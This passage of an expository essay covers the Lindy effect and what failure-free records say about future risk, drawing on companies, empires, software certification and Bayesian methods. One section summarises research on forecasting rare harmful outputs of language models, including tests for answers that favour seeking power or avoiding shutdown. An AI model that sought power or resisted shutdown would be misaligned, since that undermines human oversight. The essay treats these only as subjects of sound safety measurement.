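Iddo Eliazar proved in 2017 that if either of them is always proportional to age, lifespans must follow a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law. Something of age T then lasts at least t more years with probability

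(T/(T + t))^α.

The exponent α sets how quickly the chance of survival shrinks. The hazard rate is α/T, so doubling the age halves the hazard. For α above 1, the mean remaining life is T/(α − 1), which equals T when α = 2. Setting the chance of survival to one half gives the median remaining life, T × (2^(1/α) − 1), which equals T when α = 1. The table applies both exponents to a book that has been in print for 40 years.

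| | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining life | 40 years | Infinite |
| Median remaining life | 17 years | 40 years |
| Chance of at least 40 more years | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of at least 360 more years | 1% | 10% |

Mandelbrot and Taleb describe the mean, so their claim requires an exponent of 2. Gott's formula and the time-invariant rule have an exponent of 1, so quoting Taleb in support of that rule mixes two different forecasts. After 77 years without a nuclear exchange, an exponent of 2 gives a 22% chance of one in the next ten years, about twice the rule's 11%.

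With an exponent of 1, the mean is infinite because of small chances of lifespans far longer than any observed. Ord thinks the median is less sensitive to this problem, but he advises caution about extreme forecasts and about things that are already very old, since the effect may hold only up to some age.

### Falling hazards, winnowing and uncertainty

The most direct cause of the Lindy effect is that a thing gets stronger as it ages. For example, a company may learn from each crisis and so have a better chance of surviving the next one. Taleb has this kind of process in mind when he describes old things as aging in reverse.

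The effect can also appear when nothing gets stronger. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 machines. Half are sound and have a constant 2% chance of failing each year, while the other half have a hidden defect that raises the chance to a constant 20%.

| Age in years | Machines still working | Share with the defect | Chance of failing in the next year | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 11% | 8 years |
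| 5 | 616 | 27% | 6.8% | 19 years |
| 10 | 462 | 12% | 4.1% | 28 years |
| 20 | 340 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 33 years |
| 40 | 223 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 34 years |

The defective machines fail first, leaving the sound ones. Ord calls this winnowing. The average risk among the remaining machines falls by more than four fifths, although no individual machine has become safer.

If the factory buys a single machine and cannot tell which type it is, the same table applies, with the shares read as probabilities. After ten years without a failure, the probability that the machine is defective has fallen from 50% to 12%, although the machine has not changed. The time-invariant rule produces a Lindy effect in the same way, because the hazard rate is constant but unknown.

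In this example the effect wears off after about 20 years, when nearly all the surviving machines are sound. Their median remaining life then stays at about 34 years no matter how old they get. Ord shows that the effect can continue indefinitely only if hazard rates can be arbitrarily close to zero.

An object's estimated hazard rate can fall with age even while its true hazard rate rises. Suppose the true rate rises in proportion to age, but the slope is unknown, and every slope up to some maximum is equally likely. Long survival is such strong evidence for a gentle slope that it lowers the estimate. At great ages, the distribution of lifespans approaches a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. Ord finds that the Lindy effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, which may explain why human lifespans do not show it.

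Taleb proposed another mechanism in 2021. In his model, everything starts out equally robust. Each thing's robustness then drifts up or down at random, and the thing ends if its robustness falls to some minimum. Something old has probably drifted well above the minimum, so it has a good chance of lasting. This gives an exponent of 1/2, which makes the median remaining life three times the current age.

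### An effect in the data and an effect in the estimate

Ord separates an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in observed lifespans, from an epistemic one, which appears in a reasonable person's estimates. Data can refute a claim that an empirical effect exists. For example, if old companies close as often as young ones, companies have no empirical Lindy effect. The epistemic effect follows from what the person knew and assumed, so data cannot refute it in the same way, and it is more useful to ask whether the prior was reasonable and whether the model fits.

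If someone knows the distribution of lifespans, their estimate of remaining lifespan shows a Lindy effect only if that distribution does. An insurer with records of millions of deaths, for example, learns almost nothing about the shape of human mortality from one more customer who reaches 60.

To test for a Lindy effect in data, researchers find the fraction of a group still surviving at each age. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) recommends plotting this fraction in several ways. If its logarithm falls in a straight line against age, the hazard is constant. If its logarithm falls in a straight line against the logarithm of age, lifespans follow a power law and the chances of survival improve with age. Other researchers fit a Weibull distribution, whose hazard is proportional to age raised to the power k − 1, where k is the shape parameter. The hazard falls with age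 if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1.

### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), the largest of these tests, covers 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales to a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. It found that the risk of death was about the same at every age. Half of a group of companies disappeared in roughly ten years, whether they were new to the market or had been there for decades, and this was similar in every business sector.

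On this evidence, a company's time on the market is a poor predictor of how much longer it will last. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the "deaths" counted here, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%, so "death" seldom means failure. When Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other deaths, each occurred at a roughly constant rate.

The fit is also weaker for the oldest companies. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to the whole data set levels off with 7.5% of companies surviving. Taken literally, it implies a yearly risk of 6.8% for a newly listed company and 2.9% for one listed for 40 years, which is a Lindy effect. They acknowledge that more companies may last extremely long than a constant rate would allow. At a constant risk of 10% a year, only about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach 100 years and probably none would reach 200, yet several in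 Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, survived until 2006.

Earlier studies found that new businesses are unusually likely to fail. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe named this the liability of newness in 1965, and later researchers found it among American factories and Argentinian and Irish newspapers. They attribute it to the time a young business needs to gain skills and build relationships. These studies do not contradict the result for listed companies, because the database follows companies only after they join a stock market, and a business that fails in its first few years rarely gets that far.

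A study of West German businesses found that new firms had a short period of safety before their risk of failure rose, probably because they could live off their starting capital for a while. Daepp and colleagues also found fewer company deaths in the first few years than a constant rate would produce. Other researchers have argued that risk rises late in a company's life, as its rules pile up or its special skills become obsolete.

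*On the Mortality of Companies*, a 2022 paper with a nearly identical title, compares early company deaths to infant mortality. In its simple model, a young company dies as soon as any of its p parts fails. The share of the original companies that die at a given age falls as age increases, partly because fewer companies are left to die. At age x, on a scale from 0 to 1, this share is p(1 − x)^(p − 1) and the fraction still alive is (1 − x)^p. Dividing the first by the second gives a hazard rate of p/(1 − x), which rises with age, so the model implies the opposite of a Lindy effect.

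### Empires, states and rulers

Samuel Arbesman (2011) studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern produced when the risk of collapse stays the same as an empire ages. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the past five thousand years, which lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. An exponential distribution with that mean has a median of 207, and a standard statistical test showed no significant departure from it. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a study of how long alien civilizations might last, reports a similar pattern for past human civilizations but cautions that the sample is not representative.

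If the hazard is constant, a 500-year-old empire is no safer than a new one. But Ciliberti's test cannot exclude moderate changes in risk. It is also lenient, because the exponential distribution's mean was estimated from the same data. With that mean, the expected number of empires lasting 2,000 years in a list of 168 is only about 0.2. The list has two, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in India, although the dates of both are approximate.

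*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) studied premodern states with the methods that medical researchers use for human survival. Its sample had 324 states from five millennia, according to Washington State University. In both databases it used, a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high, as Resilience reports. A state that had lasted 150 years was therefore in more danger than one that had lasted 50, which is the reverse of the Lindy effect.

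Winnowing makes this result more convincing. If some states are more fragile than others, the fragile ones disappear first, which lowers the average risk among the survivors. For the average to rise anyway, the risk to individual states must have risen fast enough to outweigh the winnowing. The later plateau may mean that the two effects came into balance.

The disagreement with the studies of empires may come from what each counts as one state. Ciliberti's database counts the Roman and Byzantine Empires as two long-lived states, but lists every Chinese dynasty separately. Joining the dynasties would give fewer, longer lifespans. Researchers have to choose when a state begins and ends, just as they have to choose the start date of a clean record, and the choice affects the result.

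*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) gives a reason why empires might age. In its model, the burden of administration grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion and the empire shrinks. The model closely fits the territory of 14 empires. But all 14 had already declined, and every empire in the model must decline, so the fit cannot show how the risk of collapse changes with age. Showing that would require data on empires that were still growing or stable.

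The evidence on rulers is also mixed. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with half over within ten years. This is surprising because the risk of natural death rises with age, but perhaps a falling risk of overthrow offset it. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) looks only at the violent deaths of Roman emperors and finds that a power law fits the time until death, with an exponent that changes at certain points in a reign. Between those points, an emperor's risk of violent death fell the longer he ruled.

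### Products, films and encyclopedia entries

Products in a Japanese chain of convenience stores show a clear Lindy effect. According to *A Universal Lifetime Distribution for Multi-Species Systems* (2015), their time on sale fits a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of about 1/2. A product that has been on sale four times as long as another therefore has about half the other's risk of being dropped. Winnowing is the likely reason, since shops try many new products and quickly remove those that do not sell.

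The same paper finds the opposite for films. The time a film stays in circulation has a shape parameter of about 1.6, so the risk that its run will end rises with age. However, film takings followed a Lindy pattern in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data. This difference is a reason to test the exact quantity being forecast.

Wikipedia content shows some of the strongest Lindy effects. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) tracked 11,157 pieces of content, including opening sentences, section summaries and fact-box entries, through successive versions of 107 articles. Editors replaced 68% of the pieces with something meaningfully different. An algorithm grouped the content by how often and how much it changed, and Karhade fitted a Weibull distribution to six of the groups. The shape parameter was between 0.17 and 0.35 in all six. At those values, a piece of content ten times as old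 as another is about 80% less likely to be replaced on a given day.

This supports using the age of a passage to predict whether it will last, but it does not show that individual passages become more secure. Karhade suggests that passages that survive many edits are those editors have repeatedly approved. A log-normal distribution fits the lifespans even better, as Karhade would expect if each group mixes content with different typical lifespans. Under this distribution, the risk of replacement rises briefly before it falls.

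Karhade also reports falling hazards in nine of ten groups of medical data. These data came from a program that simulates patient records, so they are evidence about the program's rules, not real patients.

### Language models and AI agents

Technologies can go out of use quickly when better ones keep appearing. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) used more than 108,000 papers that cited 62 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to measure how long scientists kept using them. Trišović counted a paper as using a model only if the model helped produce a scientific result. A model's lifespan was defined as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak.

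Use of a typical model rose, peaked after about three and a half years, and then declined. Lifespan was 23% shorter for each later year of release, so a model from 2023 would last about 35% as long as one from 2019. These figures compare models released in different years, so they do not show whether a model that has lasted longer has more time left.

The oldest models lasted longest because they were released when competition was slower. Someone who pooled all the models could mistake this for a Lindy effect and conclude that age protects a model. After its peak, an aging model is usually nearing the end of its life.

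An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can also be said to survive for as long as it works on a task without failing. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord first proposed a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning that it completes half of all one-hour tasks, would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that this chance of failure, the hazard, probably falls during a task. An agent would then do better on long tasks than its half-life on short ones suggests. Winnowing could cause this, because an agent that is still going after an hour has probably been given a task that suits it.

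### How a sample can create or hide the effect

Karhade's work shows how pooling different things into one group can create a Lindy effect. To check the method, Karhade built an artificial data set with known hazard rates, part of which imitated medical measurements in intensive care, on hospital wards and in outpatient clinics. Each measurement had a constant hazard (a shape of 1), but measurements went out of date about ten times faster in intensive care than in a clinic. Fitting all the measurements together gave a shape of 0.81, a falling hazard that no measurement had. Fitting each setting separately gave shapes between 0.99 and 1.20.

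Another part of the data had a rising hazard, with a shape of 1.2, but the pooled fit gave 0.90, which made aging look like a Lindy effect. Pooling may also partly explain the Wikipedia results, although shapes as low as 0.17 to 0.35 would require very large differences within each group. Ord notes a natural example: a mixed sample of radioactive isotopes decays ever more slowly as the short-lived ones disappear, even though each isotope has a constant hazard.

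A shopkeeper who knows only that a product has been on sale for five years can reasonably use the pooled figures, because they describe products about which nothing else is known. The figures are misleading if the shopkeeper also knows what type of product it is, or if someone takes them as proof that surviving makes things stronger.

Survivorship bias, which arises when a record leaves out things that ended, can make the Lindy effect look stronger or weaker. If the factory with 1,000 machines had started its records in the tenth year, the yearly risk would seem to fall from 4.1% to 2.0% instead of from 11% to 2.0%, and most of the effect would be missing. The database of listed companies has a similar gap, with almost no company deaths in its first 20 years. Daepp and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with data from 1975 onward and got similar half-lives.

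Leaving out old things that have ended makes age look more protective than it is. People remember the ancient books still in print and the old firms still in business, and forget those that were just as old when they disappeared. A list of the world's oldest companies shows that a company can survive for a long time, but not how likely an old company is to fail.

Many things in a sample also outlast the study, so only their minimum lifespan is known. Statisticians call these lifespans censored. Leaving them out lowers the estimated lifespan. Daepp and colleagues estimated a half-life of seven years using only companies that had already died, and between 10 and 12 years when they included the survivors.

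Dropping the survivors also distorts the effect of age. Suppose companies have a constant hazard rate of 6% a year, and a study follows them for 20 years but keeps only those that died. The hazard then appears to start at 8.6% a year and reach 23% by age 15, because every company in the sample died by age 20. This false rise could hide a real Lindy effect. Trišović excluded models whose use was still growing, which tends to make recent models look short-lived. But the decline in lifespans remained strong when the analysis included only models that had been out for longer, so the exclusion probably explains only part of the decline.

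### Where age counts as evidence

Age helps predict longer survival when things differ greatly in quality, a steady test removes the weak ones, and the forecaster cannot otherwise tell them apart. Convenience-store products and Wikipedia content meet these conditions, and new businesses often do. For established companies on the stock market, age adds little information until they are very old. For premodern states, the risk of ending rose with age during the first two centuries. Even where the effect exists, the exponent varies, so the data do not support a general rule that the median remaining life equals the current age.

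Other information can also be more useful than age. Daepp and colleagues found that companies tended to last longer if they were larger when they joined the market. An investor who knows a company's size, debts and sales has little reason to rely on how long it has been listed.

Nobody can test the Lindy effect for a first nuclear exchange, because there is only one period without an exchange to study, and it has not ended. A forecaster can claim only the epistemic effect, in which a longer period without an exchange is evidence that the rate is low. The size of this effect depends on the rates that seemed possible at the start.

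Suppose the forecaster thought the rate was constant and equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 5% a year. After 77 years without an exchange, the average estimate would fall from 3% to 2.1%, and even a much longer record could not bring it below 1%. If the range had started at zero, the same record would have lowered the estimate from 2.5% to 1.2%. Someone who argues that a long peace makes a much longer one likely therefore needs a reason, other than the peace itself, to think that a very low rate was possible.

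## What an uneventful record shows when the hazard is changing

A forecaster who applies the time-invariant rule to 77 years without a nuclear exchange assumes that the danger was the same every year. Few risks are that steady, because arsenals grow and shrink, products gain users, and engineers fix old faults and introduce new ones.

When the hazard rate varies, the probability of a clean record depends on the accumulated hazard, H. This is the sum of the yearly rates or, if the rate varies continuously, the area under its curve. The probability of no event is

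exp(−H),

so the record limits only the total. With 95% confidence, H is at most 3.00. Over ten clean years, a rate of 0.3 in every year reaches that limit. So does a rate of 0.1 in each of the first nine years followed by 2.1 in the tenth. The record is equally probable in both cases, but the eleventh year looks far more dangerous in the second.

Forecasting therefore requires an assumption about how the future hazard relates to the past one. A common choice is a constant risk per use, k, with exposure counted in uses instead of years. After E units of use without the event, the likelihood is exp(−kE). With an even prior on k, the steps that led to the time-invariant rule give the chance that the next e units also pass without it:

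E/(E + e).

### A product whose use doubles every year

Suppose people used a new product for one million hours in its first year, and use has doubled every year since. Over ten years, they used it for 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 million hours without a serious accident. Next year they will use it for 1,024 million hours, slightly more than in the past ten years combined. If the risk per hour of use is constant, the chance of a first accident next year is 1,024/2,047, or 50%. Counting each year equally, regardless of use, would give 1/11, or 9%.

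The upper limit changes just as much. The highest plausible risk per unit is 3.00/1,023, which gives next year a 95% chance of at least one accident. If every year were equally risky, that chance would be 26%.

While use keeps doubling every year, a longer record without an accident doesn't lower the chance of one in the next year. After 20 years, that chance is still 50%, because each year's use exceeds all earlier use combined.

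The product may also be getting safer. If the risk per use halves every year while use doubles, the yearly hazard stays constant and the forecast returns to 9%.

| Yearly change in risk per use | Yearly change in hazard | Chance of a first accident next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles | 50% |
| Falls by a quarter | Rises by half | 34% |
| Halves | None | 9% |
| Falls by three quarters | Halves | 0.05% |

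Ten years without an accident are compatible with every row of the table if the initial risk was low enough, so the forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them. Minor failures may be common enough to show a trend, but serious ones may not follow the same trend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues against basing safety decisions for driverless cars directly on how often human drivers have to take over.

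Knowledge of comparable products can lower the forecast for a while. Suppose it counts as one virtual success in 100,000 units of use. The chance of an accident next year is then 1%. But if use kept doubling for seven more years without an accident, the chance for the following year would be 36%. By then, the product's own use would outweigh the prior.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

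Engineers who certify safety-critical software have to show in advance that it will survive far more use than they can test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

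Starting from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini get the same formula as the time-invariant rule. Engineers would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure.

A strong prior can reduce the testing needed, but only if it already supplies most of the confidence. In one example, engineers who want even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start. A developer's good record on past projects rarely justifies such a belief. By Laplace's rule, ten successful projects in a row still leave a 1/12 chance that the next one fails to meet the requirement.

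Repairing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which might do any amount of harm. Engineers can rule out such a fault with confidence only by running the repaired software for a long time, so part of the earlier record loses its value with every repair.

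Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one every 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

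Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from experiments in which programmers removed bugs one by one. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They add that a failure rate that changes during a mission would require even more testing, because testers would have to measure it at each stage.

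The cost of running many copies is a smaller obstacle for some modern software. Ten million copies running at once would accumulate 10 billion hours in six weeks. An AI developer might similarly build up a large record from short tests of a language model. But the tests must cover situations as varied as those real users would create, or they will largely repeat one another.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

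If the record alone can't justify a very low rate, engineers also have to rely on a prior, and they may find it hard to defend an exact one. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. It then takes the least favorable result among all the priors that fit those parts. Like the fifth view, it uses a set of priors, but it gives a single answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an AI model's chance of a serious failure per use is at most 1 in 100,000. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for clean tests, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. It places 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst value the assessor's belief allows, and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a model is too dangerous to accept but most likely to pass the tests. After n clean runs, the assessor's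 confidence is at least

0.9 × 0.99999^n / (0.9 × 0.99999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after 755 runs, whereas the rule of three requires 3,000. If the assessor had started out only 10% sure, it would take about 5,200 runs. The method can therefore require fewer runs than the rule of three or more, depending heavily on the initial confidence, which the assessor must justify with evidence such as the record of similar systems. No number of failure-free runs can establish a rate below 1 in 100,000 here, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is that low.

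The worst-case prior also depends on what is being estimated. A prior that gives the most cautious confidence that the failure rate is below a limit may give an optimistic estimate of the average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that engineers who reuse such a prior for another purpose will wrongly think they are being careful.

A clean record can count against a system if the tests are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as clean tests accumulate. In some cases, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none. This is plausibly because a very long clean run may mean that the tests resemble one another, so that a system that passed one would pass the rest whether or not it was safe.

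Some researchers use the method to plan staged releases, in which safe operation on a small scale supports expanding to a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". The initial confidence matters because, as the doubling example shows, without it each doubling of total use has only an even chance of passing without a failure.

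### How much of a record carries over to a new version

A new version of a system may have a different hazard rate, so its developer must decide how much of the old version's record still counts. Some standards allow none of it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable.

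Alternatively, the assessor can state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the AI model above has passed its 755 runs and the developer then retrains it. The assessor has no other information about the new version and still wants 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the number of further clean runs needed.

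| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean runs needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 206 |
| 80% | 1,929 |

One percentage point of doubt that the new version is at least as good as the old one adds more than a quarter of the original amount of testing. An assessor who is 80% confident of this still needs over twice as many runs for the new version as for the old one. The assessor's trust in the new version rests only on its comparison with the old one, which there was a direct reason to trust.

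A longer record for the old version can increase the number of runs the new version must pass. If the old version had passed 100,000 runs instead of 755, the requirement at 80% confidence would rise from 1,929 to about 2,700. A record that long suggests that the old version hardly ever fails, so a new version could be worse and still be fairly safe. Under the least favorable prior, however, any worse version is just over the limit.

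*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the expected failure rate instead of a confidence limit. In one example, the assessor was 99% sure that the old system failed in at most 1 in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one was no worse. The new system's worst-case expected failure rate was 5.1 per 1,000 uses after ten failure-free tests and 1.04 after 1,000, and no amount of testing could bring it below 1. When the assessor also gave the old system a 50% chance of being perfect, the rate could fall below 1, and 10,000 failure-free tests brought it down to 0.04.

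They also warn that using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one seems cautious but can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. An upgrade may turn a system that fails often, which tests would soon expose, into one that fails just rarely enough to pass them. In one of their examples, this prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 per 100,000 after 100,000 clean tests, while the worst case is 2.6 per 100,000.

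The reason for expecting an improvement therefore matters, and Salako and colleagues compare several. Better development methods make better systems on average, but a particular system may be an exception. Fixing known defects usually helps, though some fixes create new ones. Adding an independent monitor that can stop dangerous actions gives a stronger reason, because the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed. By this reasoning, an AI developer who adds a separate safety filter to an unchanged model can rely more on the past record than one who retrains the model, since retraining may change its behavior in any situation.

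*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from one context counts in another. In its example, a driverless car has operated in winter and will now operate in summer, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper also classifies retraining as a change of context, but it leaves changes to the system itself for future work, so the figure is at most a rough guide for AI models.

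The chance that at least one update did harm also grows with the number of updates. If each of ten updates independently has a 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of them did harm is about 60%. When a developer releases often, most of a product's long record will come from earlier versions of the model, not the one people are using.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Even when the model stays the same, it may face far more requests in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular language models receive billions a day. The paper's method gets more information from a test in which the unwanted behavior never occurred by measuring how close each request came to producing it.

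A language model can give different answers to the same request. If it refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000, a single trial will probably show only a refusal. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for, by sampling many answers or by computing the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

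They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They find that −ln Q(n) tends to fall by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. For example, if −ln Q(n) is 10 at n = 100 and 7 at n = 1,000, the factor is 0.7, and the next values would be 4.9 at n = 10,000 and about 3.4 at n = 100,000.

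| Size of the group of requests | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the top request produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% |

A developer can measure the first two values in a test of a thousand requests, even if none produces a harmful answer, and then extrapolate the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

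The tests used Anthropic's Claude models and requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests estimated the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given request produces the harmful output) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

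The total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The method can also forecast this total risk.

These results show that a test without failures can still provide evidence of future risk. But the largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of requests. The test requests also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), found that on toxic prompts from real conversations, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. It proposes training models so that their rare failures follow the expected pattern more closely.

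Measuring rare behavior directly avoids some of the extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often, and corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Studying rare answers this way takes fewer samples, but the developer still has to choose the right requests. OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as losing resolution when events become rare enough.

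All these methods test for a behavior that the developer has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead sets a rule for when to stop testing, based on the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen, the quantity that the Good-Turing method estimates. The rule remains valid even though the test results determine when testing stops. But without assumptions about how varied the failures are, a developer cannot know before testing how much a given number of tests will lower that chance, because there could be many kinds of failure, each very rare.

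### Near misses and accident precursors

A request that almost produces a harmful answer resembles a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, similarly recommend dividing complex systems that have never failed into parts or processes that do have failure data. Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war uses the same idea, multiplying the chances of successive steps toward war.

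Suppose a plant manager expects one dangerous situation every ten years and thinks each has a 10% chance of becoming an accident. The expected accident rate is then 1% a year. For the rate of dangerous situations, the manager uses a Gamma(1, 10) prior, which has the weight of having observed one situation in ten years. For the chance that a situation becomes an accident, the manager uses a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has the weight of having observed one accident in ten situations. The plant then runs for ten years without an accident.

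| What the manager knows about the ten years | Expected accidents per year |
|---|---|
| No accidents, near misses unknown | 0.8% |
| No accidents and no near misses | 0.5% |
| No accidents and five near misses | 2.0% |

Five near misses raise the estimated rate of dangerous situations from 0.1 to 6/20, or 0.3, a year. Because none became an accident, they also lower the estimated chance that the next dangerous situation will, from 1/10 to 1/15. Multiplying 0.3 by 1/15 gives a 2% annual chance of an accident, twice the starting estimate. A manager who counted only accidents would have lowered the estimate instead.

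People often notice only the reassuring effect. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people tend to judge near misses as successes, even though chance helped to prevent the failure. They then feel safer, which can lead them to take more risk just when they should take less. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss encourages risk-taking when people see it as a disaster they escaped, but caution when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

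The manager is sometimes right to feel safer. If the manager had already known that dangerous situations occur once every two years, five in ten years would be no surprise. The only new information would be that none became an accident, which would lower the estimated chance of an accident from 5% to 3.3% a year. A rise in near misses may also come from better reporting rather than greater danger, so the manager needs to know whether staff have started to record events they used to ignore.

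## Events that would have left no one to record them

A plant manager can count accidents and near misses because someone survives to report them. An event that would have killed everyone is missing from every observer's record, whether the event was very unlikely or the observers were very lucky, so the record may seem to be no evidence of how likely the event was. Possible examples are a huge asteroid impact, a supervolcano eruption, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

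### The argument for an anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the rate of events that would have left no one to record them. "Anthropic" here refers to the way observers' existence limits what they can observe. One example is an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humans would have a 10% chance of surviving it.

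Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and on the other 500 there is one, which the inhabitants of only 50 planets survive. That leaves observers on 550 planets, and just 50 of those planets, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the share that survivors see by a factor of

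(1 − P + PQ)/Q.

This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody can survive an eruption, no inhabited planet has one in its past, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly cause extinction. They describe histories that no observer could find in the record as lying in an anthropic shadow.

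Ćirković and colleagues use this argument against a well-known case for the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions than any accelerator, and that the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that if a collision had triggered vacuum decay, nobody would exist to record it.

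### Survival as evidence of a low rate

Critics reply that high rates would probably have prevented us from existing, so our existence is evidence against high rates. Crisford illustrates this with Russian roulette in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000.

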